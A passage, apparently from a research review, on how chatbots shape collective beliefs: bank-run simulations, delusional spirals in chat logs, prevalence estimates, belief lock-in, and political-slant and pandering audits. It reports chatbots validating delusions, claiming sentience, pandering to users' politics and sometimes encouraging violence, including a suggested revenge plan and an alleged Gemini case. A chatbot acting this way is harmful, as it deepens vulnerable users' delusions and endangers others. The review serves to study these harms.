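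Other researchers have used language models as the depositors. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) found that more connections between depositors made withdrawal cascades more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. Distress also spread between banks much more readily once information spillover passed a certain rate. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), 15 AI depositors chose over 12 rounds whether to withdraw, and the bank failed in 77 percent of simulations. With four of the seven models, it failed every time.

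In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four AI models a trading experiment that 32 finance professionals had already done. Participants traded an asset using private hints and the record of earlier trades. Information cascades were much less common among the models, accounting for between 0 and 9 percent of their decisions, compared with about 20 percent of the professionals'. When the models did ignore their hints, they traded against the crowd. The result depended on details such as signal color, though. The models made very few sensible decisions when red meant good news and green meant bad news.

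Other studies of simulated markets are less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders, like many human investors, expect past price movements to continue. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market of AI traders will produce a bubble.

Different incentives probably explain most of the contrast between the bank runs and Hansen and Lee's experiment. A trader with a good private hint can profit by ignoring the crowd, but a depositor can't, because each withdrawal leaves less money for those who stay. Withdrawing is therefore a sensible response to other people's withdrawals, and an AI can recommend it without feeling fear.

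Suppose a bank can pay only 30 of its 100 depositors at short notice, and all 100 ask the same chatbot about a rumour that the bank is in trouble. Withdrawing costs a depositor almost nothing if the rumour is false and saves their money if it is true, so "Move it, just in case" is good advice for any one of them. But the bank fails if more than 30 follow it. The chatbot could leave every depositor feeling calmer while giving this advice. Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) quotes a related warning from Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify volatility.

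Fu and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 26 percent by letting depositors form coalitions whose members committed to leave their money in. This worked best when many joined early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. The team set up banks that could survive or fail depending on what depositors did, so neither figure estimates how often real banks would fail. The improvement came from coordinating the depositors, which a chatbot advising each of them separately doesn't do.

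### From a calmer user to a calmer crowd

Calming individuals can make a crowd look angrier. Suppose ten parents plan to comment on a school closure, six of them mildly annoyed and four furious, and each talks to a chatbot first. Five of the mildly annoyed parents feel better and don't post, while the furious ones post as planned. The ten parents are now less angry on average, but other parents see only the comments, and 80 percent of those are furious instead of 40 percent.

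*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023) describes an early field experiment in which a bot replied to harmful tweets. In three of four comparisons, those tweets gained fewer likes per new view than tweets without a bot reply, by 23 percent at most. The lower rate could reflect fewer likes or more views, and more views would mean that more people saw the hateful message.

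The letters in Cheng and colleagues' experiments are the closest measure here of what a chatbot's user passes on, but they show only what the user wrote. To measure the effect on other people, researchers could give a chatbot to one randomly chosen member of each group and track the mood of the others. Suppose the chatbot reduced that member's anger by 5 points out of 100, about as much as hiding hostile posts did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, and a friend's anger fell by a tenth as much. If the standard deviation of anger between people is 25 points, the friend's change would be 0.02 standard deviations, the same as the largest effect in the Facebook experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 39,000 friends of chatbot users and as many people in a control group.

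## Records of real conversations

Most experiments use short, paid conversations, but a chat log can run to tens of thousands of messages over several months, written by someone who took part voluntarily. If beliefs build up slowly, a log is more likely to show it than a ten-minute conversation.

Conversation logs have no control group, so they can't show what a user would have come to believe without the chatbot. The people in the logs are seldom typical, because researchers depend on donated transcripts or one company's records. And researchers learn what a user told her friends only if she mentioned it to the chatbot.

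### The belief amplification framework

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and a chatbot can fall into a similar pattern, which they call bidirectional belief amplification.

Suppose a man tells a sycophantic chatbot that he suspects his colleagues were laughing at him in a meeting, and the chatbot agrees that the laughter sounds pointed. He takes this as outside confirmation from a listener who seems knowledgeable and kind. He becomes surer, and his next message is more suspicious. The chatbot bases its next answer on the conversation so far, including that message, so its answer becomes more suspicious too.

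In Chandra and colleagues' model, even a perfectly rational user could spiral. Dohnány and colleagues add human weaknesses, such as people's preference for information that fits what they already believe. They also describe a second loop, in which the belief is about the chatbot itself. Someone who comes to see it as a friend, or as conscious, may trust it more and spend less time with people who would question that belief. They expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk, partly because such people tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

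The team illustrated the idea with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot's answers drift towards the paranoia in the user's messages, but hardly any evidence about people, because a language model also played the employee.

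### Nineteen delusional spirals

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The team left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how often conversations turn delusional.

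The team defined 28 codes, such as "chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a Gemini model apply them because there were too many messages to read closely. On a sample of 560 messages, the model matched the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of users' messages. It also found that the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent.

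Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the AI expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who already planned to talk for a long time may have been more likely to turn romantic.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of messages to estimate who was influencing whom. Their model predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it:

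$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self}} + \beta_{\text{other}}\,z_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha$ is the speaker's baseline. Each $z$ tracks one party, either the speaker or the other. It rises whenever that party endorses a delusion, then shrinks by a fixed proportion every turn. The $\beta$ values measure how strongly that history affects $P$. Each of the two speakers can be influenced by their own history and by the other's, which gives four pathways.

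| Pathway | Initial strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest initial effect on the chatbot, but only about 1 percent of that effect remained three turns later. The chatbot's influence on the user started weaker but lasted longer, with 8 percent remaining after three turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, with 44 percent remaining.

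People's messages influenced their own later messages for almost as long as chatbots' messages influenced theirs. The chatbots' total influence on themselves was larger mainly because they endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages, compared with 15.3 percent for users, so a new endorsement often arrived before the effect of the last one had faded. This suggests that a chatbot needs to recover after a bad answer, when its own endorsement is already in the transcript, as well as answer the first strange message well.

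Stanford researchers have tested part of this by replaying real delusional conversations to other models. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour more often when it received more of the earlier conversation. This is stronger evidence than the logs alone because the researchers controlled how much text the model received. However, the added text included the user's messages as well as the chatbot's.

The chatbot's influence on the user is harder to establish. When Mehta and colleagues removed that influence from their model, the model fitted the data much worse, and the difference was too large to be due to chance. But the chatbot's replies could predict the user's messages without affecting them. If a man in a manic episode writes grandiose messages all night, the chatbot's replies would help predict his next message simply because they reflect his state.

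Errors in the labels make this problem worse. Judged against human raters, the labelling model missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages, and a third of those it marked as delusional were not. When the model misses a delusional message, the chatbot's reply may still echo the delusion. The reply can then predict the user's next message even if it didn't influence the user, because it reflects the delusion that the label missed. The model also labelled each message using the three before it as context, which could make neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were.

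Mehta and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation, and they point out that an experiment to induce delusions would be unethical. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could help them check whether symptoms began before the conversations did.

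### How common these conversations are

A company can search the conversations of all its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates based on ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI published alongside changes meant to improve ChatGPT's answers. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, and for signs that the user had adopted the distorted view.

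Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a search of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a search of the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. According to Moore and colleagues, a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 of them.

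| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Messages |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | Messages |
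| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Psychiatric News | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 0.013% (28 people) | 215,712 mental health patients |
| PsyPost | Possible harm of any kind from a chatbot | About 0.07% (38 people) | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients |

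Several of these similar-looking rates count different things. OpenAI's first figure counts people and its second counts messages, so a person who sends 200 messages in a week, one of them alarming, raises the first figure much more than the second.

Small rates can still mean many people. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cites OpenAI's 0.07 percent alongside the 800 million weekly users its chief executive had recently reported. Multiplying the two gives 560,000 people a week. Sharma and colleagues similarly estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

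The 560,000 figure could be much too high, because when a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for most of the cases flagged. Suppose 0.02 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would flag 0.066 percent of all users, close to OpenAI's figure, and about three-quarters of those flags would be mistakes. OpenAI gives the same warning about its estimates. The figure also doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT, since psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots and some people who already have them use ChatGPT.

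The Vanderbilt study comes closest to separating these possibilities. In 64 percent of its 28 cases, the chatbot had worsened symptoms that the patient already had. In another 21 percent, the delusion was about the chatbot. The chatbot rarely set off new symptoms. Sixty-one percent of these patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 percent of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. That fits the idea that people are most open to a chatbot's explanations while they are still trying to make sense of strange experiences, but the evidence is tentative because each group had only 28 people, all from one hospital. The study also probably missed some cases, because it relied on clinicians to record that a patient had used a chatbot.

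Less dramatic distortions are more common. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for some distortion, including of users' values and actions, in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Distorted views of reality most often concerned what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and the chatbot usually validated the user's theory without inventing anything. Some users sent messages drafted by the chatbot and later regretted it, so a chatbot that confirms a suspicion about someone can affect that person within minutes.

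Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. These conversations also received a thumbs-up more often than average. The rise may reflect a change in who rates conversations. Their higher approval rate is a problem for any company that trains its chatbot on ratings.

### Could a whole population lock in a false belief?

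Users also influence chatbots through training. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could entrench a false belief in a whole population. In their model, many users and one chatbot estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making noisy measurements of it and tells the chatbot her current belief. The chatbot pools these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes her earlier belief, so she counts that belief twice.

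Suppose there are $n$ users, the chatbot counts each user's confidence at a fraction $\lambda_1$ of its stated value, and each user counts the chatbot's at a fraction $\lambda_2$. Confidence that travels from the chatbot to the users and back is then multiplied by

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

This product works much like a reproduction number. If it is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually learns the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Chance results in the first few measurements then determine what everyone believes, and later evidence can't correct it. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both fractions exceed one-tenth.

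That threshold is low because the chatbot adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, giving each of the 100 users a weight of one-hundredth, the product would equal $\lambda_2$, and false beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount opinions more as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge from sources other than users would work against lock-in. The theorem shows how mutual trust could lock a population into false beliefs, but not that any real chatbot is near the threshold.

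Their simulation used 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether history will judge the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure for not retiring sooner. In each round they consulted an "authority", a copy of the same model that had read and summarized all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. But the instructions specified how much the agents should trust the authority, and Chuang and colleagues found that simulated people agree with one another too readily even without such instructions.

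The team then looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people who used a site offering access to ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. It is 0 if the concepts are identical and 1 if they are unrelated, and it would be 0.5 if everything people wrote about fell within one cluster of a few thousand concepts.

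For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 percent of users, to check whether a change in who used the site explained the result. In this group, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and neither was in the main measure.

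A feedback loop of beliefs is only one possible reason for the turns. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it more of those, or it may refuse some requests that the old one accepted. Two of the three switches were to versions that OpenAI had dated 25 January 2024, so a single change in the news or in the site's users could have affected both. The loop also requires that OpenAI trained the new versions on conversations like these, and the researchers don't know whether it did.

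The measure tracks belief only loosely. Two people arguing opposite sides of the abortion debate use many of the same concepts, so a population could become unanimous about abortion without the measure falling much. The measure could also fall because people started asking for help with the same school essay. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and can't yet say why the drops occurred. A company could find out more by giving randomly chosen users the new version later than others.

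### From private spirals to groups

Large numbers of private delusions don't amount to a cascade. Suppose all 560,000 people flagged in a week really had a delusion, and every ten believers, including new ones, convinced one more person on average. There would be about 622,000 believers in total, and nine in ten of them would not have been convinced by another believer.

Some users try to convince others. One of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants tried to found a church, writing at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Two felt they had to take their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. Sharma and colleagues describe users who wrote documents and prepared public announcements based on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. These records don't include other people's reactions, so they don't establish that anybody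 was persuaded.

Another participant had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. A stranger could paste the same text, and their own chatbot might then appear to confirm the belief that came with it. Such a belief could therefore spread more easily than an ordinary private conviction.

Chatbots could also lead people who have never met to such similar beliefs that they look like a movement. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient, and about half developed pseudoscientific theories. Most of those whose chatbot is known had used the same model, so a bias in that model may have led them separately to similar ideas. Recruiting through a support group and news stories about such cases would also have made the participants more alike. If people like these found one another online, each might take the others'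 stories as independent confirmation.

The Human Line Project, the best-documented community in these studies, brings together people who feel that chatbots harmed them. Its members gave researchers many of the logs. Meeting others with the same story can help people hold on to a belief, but in this group it can evidently help them question one.

Violence is a separate concern because one person acting alone can do great harm. Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3 percent, though the paper elsewhere gives the rate of encouragement as 17 percent. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

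The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2025. According to a lawsuit by his family, he began using Google's Gemini that August for help with travel plans and writing. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini later declared its love for him, persuaded him that federal agents were watching him, and sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck came. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play and that its models are "not perfect".

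According to the article, the chatbot started the man's radicalization rather than merely assisting it. This is the family's claim, which a court would have to weigh against Google's account and whatever else was happening in his life. Even if the family is right, the account involves only one man and one chatbot, with no recruiter or followers.

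## Audits and surveys of chatbots in use

Most of the chat logs researchers have read closely come from people in trouble. Auditors can test how a chatbot responds to other users by asking it the same questions many times, varying the user information it is given and comparing the answers. Audits can't show whether anyone's opinion changed, so researchers also survey users and study what people post.

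### The Financial Times analysis

For his March 2026 article, Burn-Murdoch had chatbots talk with simulated users. They discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Half the simulated users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots using polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

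Burn-Murdoch found that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them about as strongly towards the centre-left. This pushed most people slightly to one side but pulled hardliners at both ends towards the centre, even when the chatbot knew their politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism.

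No real person took part, so the analysis measures what chatbots say and not how opinions change. In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion with fixed weights:

$$\text{new opinion} = 0.8 \times \text{user's position} + 0.2 \times \text{chatbot's position}.$$

On a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), if a chatbot's answers sit at 40, the formula moves a user at 90 to 80, a user at 10 to 16, and a user at 50 to 48. Because it moves everyone towards the chatbot, a hardliner becomes more moderate unless the chatbot's answer is at least as extreme as her own view. The analysis therefore shows that the chatbots' answers were usually less extreme than the hardliners' opinions, whereas a thoroughly sycophantic chatbot would have matched its users' opinions and moved nobody.

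The size of the shift is much less certain. Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 percent weight draws on a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people. A 20 percent pull towards one common position would narrow the partisan gap by a fifth, but when Hewitt and colleagues had real people talk with default chatbots, the gap hardly changed.

The narrowing also depends on who uses which chatbot. Suppose liberals average 30 and conservatives 70. If both groups consult the chatbot at 40, the gap between them falls from 40 to 32 under the formula. If conservatives switch to a chatbot at 60, the gap falls only to 36.

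*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the personal blog From Arse to Elbow, questions where the centre of the scale lies. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that the survey questions emphasised differences between the parties and that the far-left position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, "moderate" here means somewhere between the two parties. The blogger uses the example of climate change to point out that expert opinion needn't lie there.

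### Which way chatbots lean

Other auditors mostly agree that ChatGPT leans left, but they disagree about Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports an audit of more than 3,100 questions in which Grok showed mainly right-leaning bias, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly left-leaning bias. But according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, a Washington Post investigation found that even Grok leaned left more often than not. In that investigation, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of cases.

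Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. The design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Most voters also let a chatbot hedge, so the leaning found in the test may barely show in ordinary answers.

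In a study described by Stanford's Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from eight companies' models. On 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. A slant shared by so many products could bias users in the same direction, even if each product also moderates its most extreme users.

Audits go out of date quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that chatbots change often and that researchers usually can't go back to see what one told voters a month earlier. Chara Podimata of MIT, who worked on an audit of 16 million answers about the 2024 election, told Fortune (2025) that researchers should repeat such work at every election.

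### Whether advertising will change the answers

Brady and Finkel doubt that chatbots will stay moderate. In their reply of June 2026, they point out that the encouraging experiments on conspiracy theories and partisan attitudes used chatbots that researchers had designed to challenge people. This is a fair warning about those experiments, but Conlon and Schwardmann's imitation of ChatGPT also drew people with opposite leanings closer together without being designed to challenge them. The benefit therefore doesn't always depend on an instruction to disagree.

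They add that today's chatbots already tell users what they want to hear, and *AI Pandering* (2026) supports this claim. In this audit, language models posed as users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. With different users, they also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources. They adapted most to users with extreme views.

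This result is compatible with Burn-Murdoch's, because a chatbot can move towards a user's position and still be less extreme than she is. If a chatbot at 40 shifts to 70 for a user at 90, she moves to 86 under the formula, whereas she would have moved to 80 if the chatbot had stayed at 40. Pandering therefore reduces the moderating effect from 10 points to 4.

Brady and Finkel are mainly concerned about how chatbots make money. OpenAI put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were earning at an annualized rate of more than $100 million. Google has told advertisers that it plans to bring ads to Gemini. OpenAI says that "ads do not influence the answers", but Brady and Finkel reply that this misses the point. They argue that Facebook didn't set out to polarize Americans either, but did so because it needed users' attention.

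They offer no evidence that this has happened to a chatbot. An auditor could look for it by sending the same questions every month from accounts with and without advertisements. The argument also depends on validation keeping people coming back, which the experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann support only in part. Those experiments measured reactions to short conversations, which may not predict which product people still use a year later.

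### One chatbot, 160 accounts

To test personalization, researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races in the 2026 midterms. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension sent questions through each participant's own account about the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Participants told the researchers their party and ideology, but the researchers didn't pass these answers on to ChatGPT.

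ChatGPT answered each question twice with its memory on and twice with it off. One model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. Suppose two answers with memory off score −1 and −0.5, and two with memory on score 0 and 0.5. Answers from the same setting differ by 0.5 points, while answers from different settings differ by 1 point on average. The team would attribute the extra 0.5 points to memory.

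Most of the results below come from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Tameez (2026) quotes the results on length and government websites in a Nieman Lab item with the same title.

| What the team measured | Result with memory on |
|---|---|
| Extra difference in slant, beyond ordinary variation | 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points) |
| Shift towards the user's own party | 0.10 standard deviations |
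| Outright endorsements of a candidate | 2 of the 576 voting-advice answers in both settings, both with memory on |
| Length | 3% shorter |
| Citations of government websites | Slightly less frequent |
| Sources and tone overall | No substantial difference |

Both slant results are statistically significant, and memory changed the slant most on questions about news. The team thinks the partisan differences come from what the answers emphasize. In one case, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on.

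So personalization does make a shared source give different people different answers, but on average the difference is small. If answers move 0.10 standard deviations towards each side, those given to Democrats and Republicans will be 0.2 standard deviations further apart, or about one-sixth of a point on a scale that spans six points. For these questions, the result is much closer to Matthews's picture of a chatbot that behaves much the same for everyone than to a separate reality for each user.

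A small average shift could still come from a few large changes. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, but with memory on got one rated −3, which recommended the Democratic candidate. If one answer in 36 moved three points towards the user's party and the rest didn't move, the average shift would be about what the team found.

The audit may also underestimate personalization in ordinary use. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location, so the baseline was already somewhat personalized. Participants sent prepared questions, whereas someone who distrusts a candidate might reveal that by asking why he lies so much. Longer conversations like those in *AI Pandering* would also give the chatbot more to adapt to. The figures are preliminary, and there is no comparable measurement from before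 ChatGPT carried advertisements, so they can't show whether Brady and Finkel's prediction is correct.

### What voters learned and how sure they felt

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* summarizes British research on chatbots and political knowledge that combined a survey with randomized experiments. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 2,499 adults around the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 percent said they had asked for information directly relevant to their vote, which amounts to 13 percent of eligible voters.

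In the experiments, 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. The result held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

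The team assigned the tools at random, so the results are strong evidence about short research sessions with the models of the time. They give little reason to expect that replacing a search engine with a chatbot will make false rumours spread further. But people who use a chatbot to confirm what they already believe may ask leading questions and get worse answers. The test covered claims that researchers could mark as true or false, so the results are less informative about disputes over values.

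The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, questioned more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that the more these people talked to AI, the more certain they became. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* adds that people found AI nearly three times less likely than social media to make them doubt their views. It calls this a "sycophancy loop". Yet 77 percent of respondents wanted AI to do better at offering alternative views and corrections.

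These answers don't establish a loop. On social media, people run into strangers who disagree with them, often rudely, while many questions to a chatbot are about things like recipes or spreadsheets and give people no reason to doubt their beliefs. Greater certainty can also be justified, as it would be if someone in the British experiments had just checked a true claim. To detect sycophancy, the surveyors would need to ask about particular beliefs and find out which were true.

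The project also found that people prone to delusional ideas were more likely to turn to AI to validate beliefs that the people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37). Sceptical friends can stop a rumour, and a chatbot that takes the believer's side weakens that check. But delusional thinking was also correlated with secrecy in this survey, and people who keep a belief secret don't spread it.

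### Political arguments after ChatGPT's release

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for ChatGPT's effects in what people wrote publicly. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest political forum, covering three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and the same months a year earlier. A program scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those used in Congress, where Republicans prefer "death tax" to "estate tax".

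The team concludes that ChatGPT made liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative, and made the discussion less hostile. But the paper's figures cast doubt on the claim about polarization when the two years are looked at separately.

| Change in average slant after 30 November | Comparison year | ChatGPT year | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
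| Conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

In the year of ChatGPT's launch, neither group's slant changed much. The estimated effect exists because both groups had drifted towards the middle a year earlier, and that drift is probably an artefact. The team classed authors as liberal or conservative by what they wrote between 1 June and 1 December 2021, a period that includes the comparison year's "before" months. Some authors will have been classed as liberal because their writing was unusually liberal that autumn, and it then returned to its usual slant in the winter. This drift was over by autumn 2022. Hruschka and Appel's control group probably became milder because of the same selection effect.

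The effect was also about four times as large among people who seldom commented, which fits this explanation because the team had classified them from only a few comments. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that these people used ChatGPT more. They also reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched a year earlier and found no polarization, but this test couldn't have exposed the artefact, because the artefact would have looked like moderation with the earlier date.

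The evidence for a fall in hostility is stronger, since hostile language did decline in the ChatGPT year. But ChatGPT may not be the cause. The midterm elections were three weeks before the launch, so the "before" months included a national campaign, while the comparison year had none. Relative to that year, hostility also fell more among frequent commenters, who the team thinks were less likely to have used ChatGPT.

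Comparing individual replies is more informative. Replies that a detector attributed to ChatGPT leaned further towards the slant of what they were answering than human replies did. This would reinforce agreement between allies and soften arguments between opponents. But the slant score is based on phrases, so it can't distinguish agreeing with a view from repeating its wording. A reply that restates the case against "the death tax" before rejecting it may still be scored as conservative.

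### How many people ask about politics

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that fears about AI's effect on public opinion are probably exaggerated, because most people consume little political news and will probably continue to, and because lasting changes in opinion are hard to produce on a large scale. On this view, AI will mostly reinforce existing habits.

Usage figures support this view only roughly, because they vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 percent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of adults used chatbots and 42 percent of those users searched for information with them, so only about a fifth of all adults used chatbots to search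 for information of any kind. The 40 percent figure probably reflects a broader question, or people who had encountered AI in some other form. About 65 percent of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, which they can read without seeking a chatbot's opinion.

Suppose asking a chatbot about politics moves a person's opinion by 3 points on a 100-point scale. The national average would then move by about a quarter of a point if 8 percent of adults asked, and by 1.2 points if 40 percent did. After the midterms, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, called it an uncontroversial early verdict that AI hadn't decided many votes. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with such small shifts.

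Limited exposure to chatbots is a better reason to expect a small effect on average opinion than a small effect on cascades. Suppose 10 percent of adults consult a chatbot, and the same people write half of all political posts. If the chatbot shifted its users' opinions by 3 points, the average adult would move by only 0.3 points directly, but the average post would move by 1.5 points if users' posts shifted as much as their opinions. People who never use a chatbot would read those posts. The surveys don't establish whether chatbot users are the people who post most.

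People who ask chatbots about politics tend to use the same product. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, by the company Evertune, reports that 70 to 85 percent of people in its data who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. The data come from a commercial panel, so the exact share is uncertain. If it is roughly right, a change to ChatGPT could shift most of the answers to these questions at once.

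People may also use chatbots differently in a crisis than they ordinarily do. After a shooting or a rumour about a bank, people who normally ignore the news may all want an explanation at once. A survey of how often they ask chatbots about elections can't predict how many would ask one about the crisis.

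## Chatbots that answer in public threads

On X, someone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and Grok will answer publicly in the same thread. X opened this service to all users in March 2025, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, runs a similar account there. Unlike private answers, these replies can reach other readers while they are still deciding whether to believe or share the post.

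### How good the answers are, and who believes them

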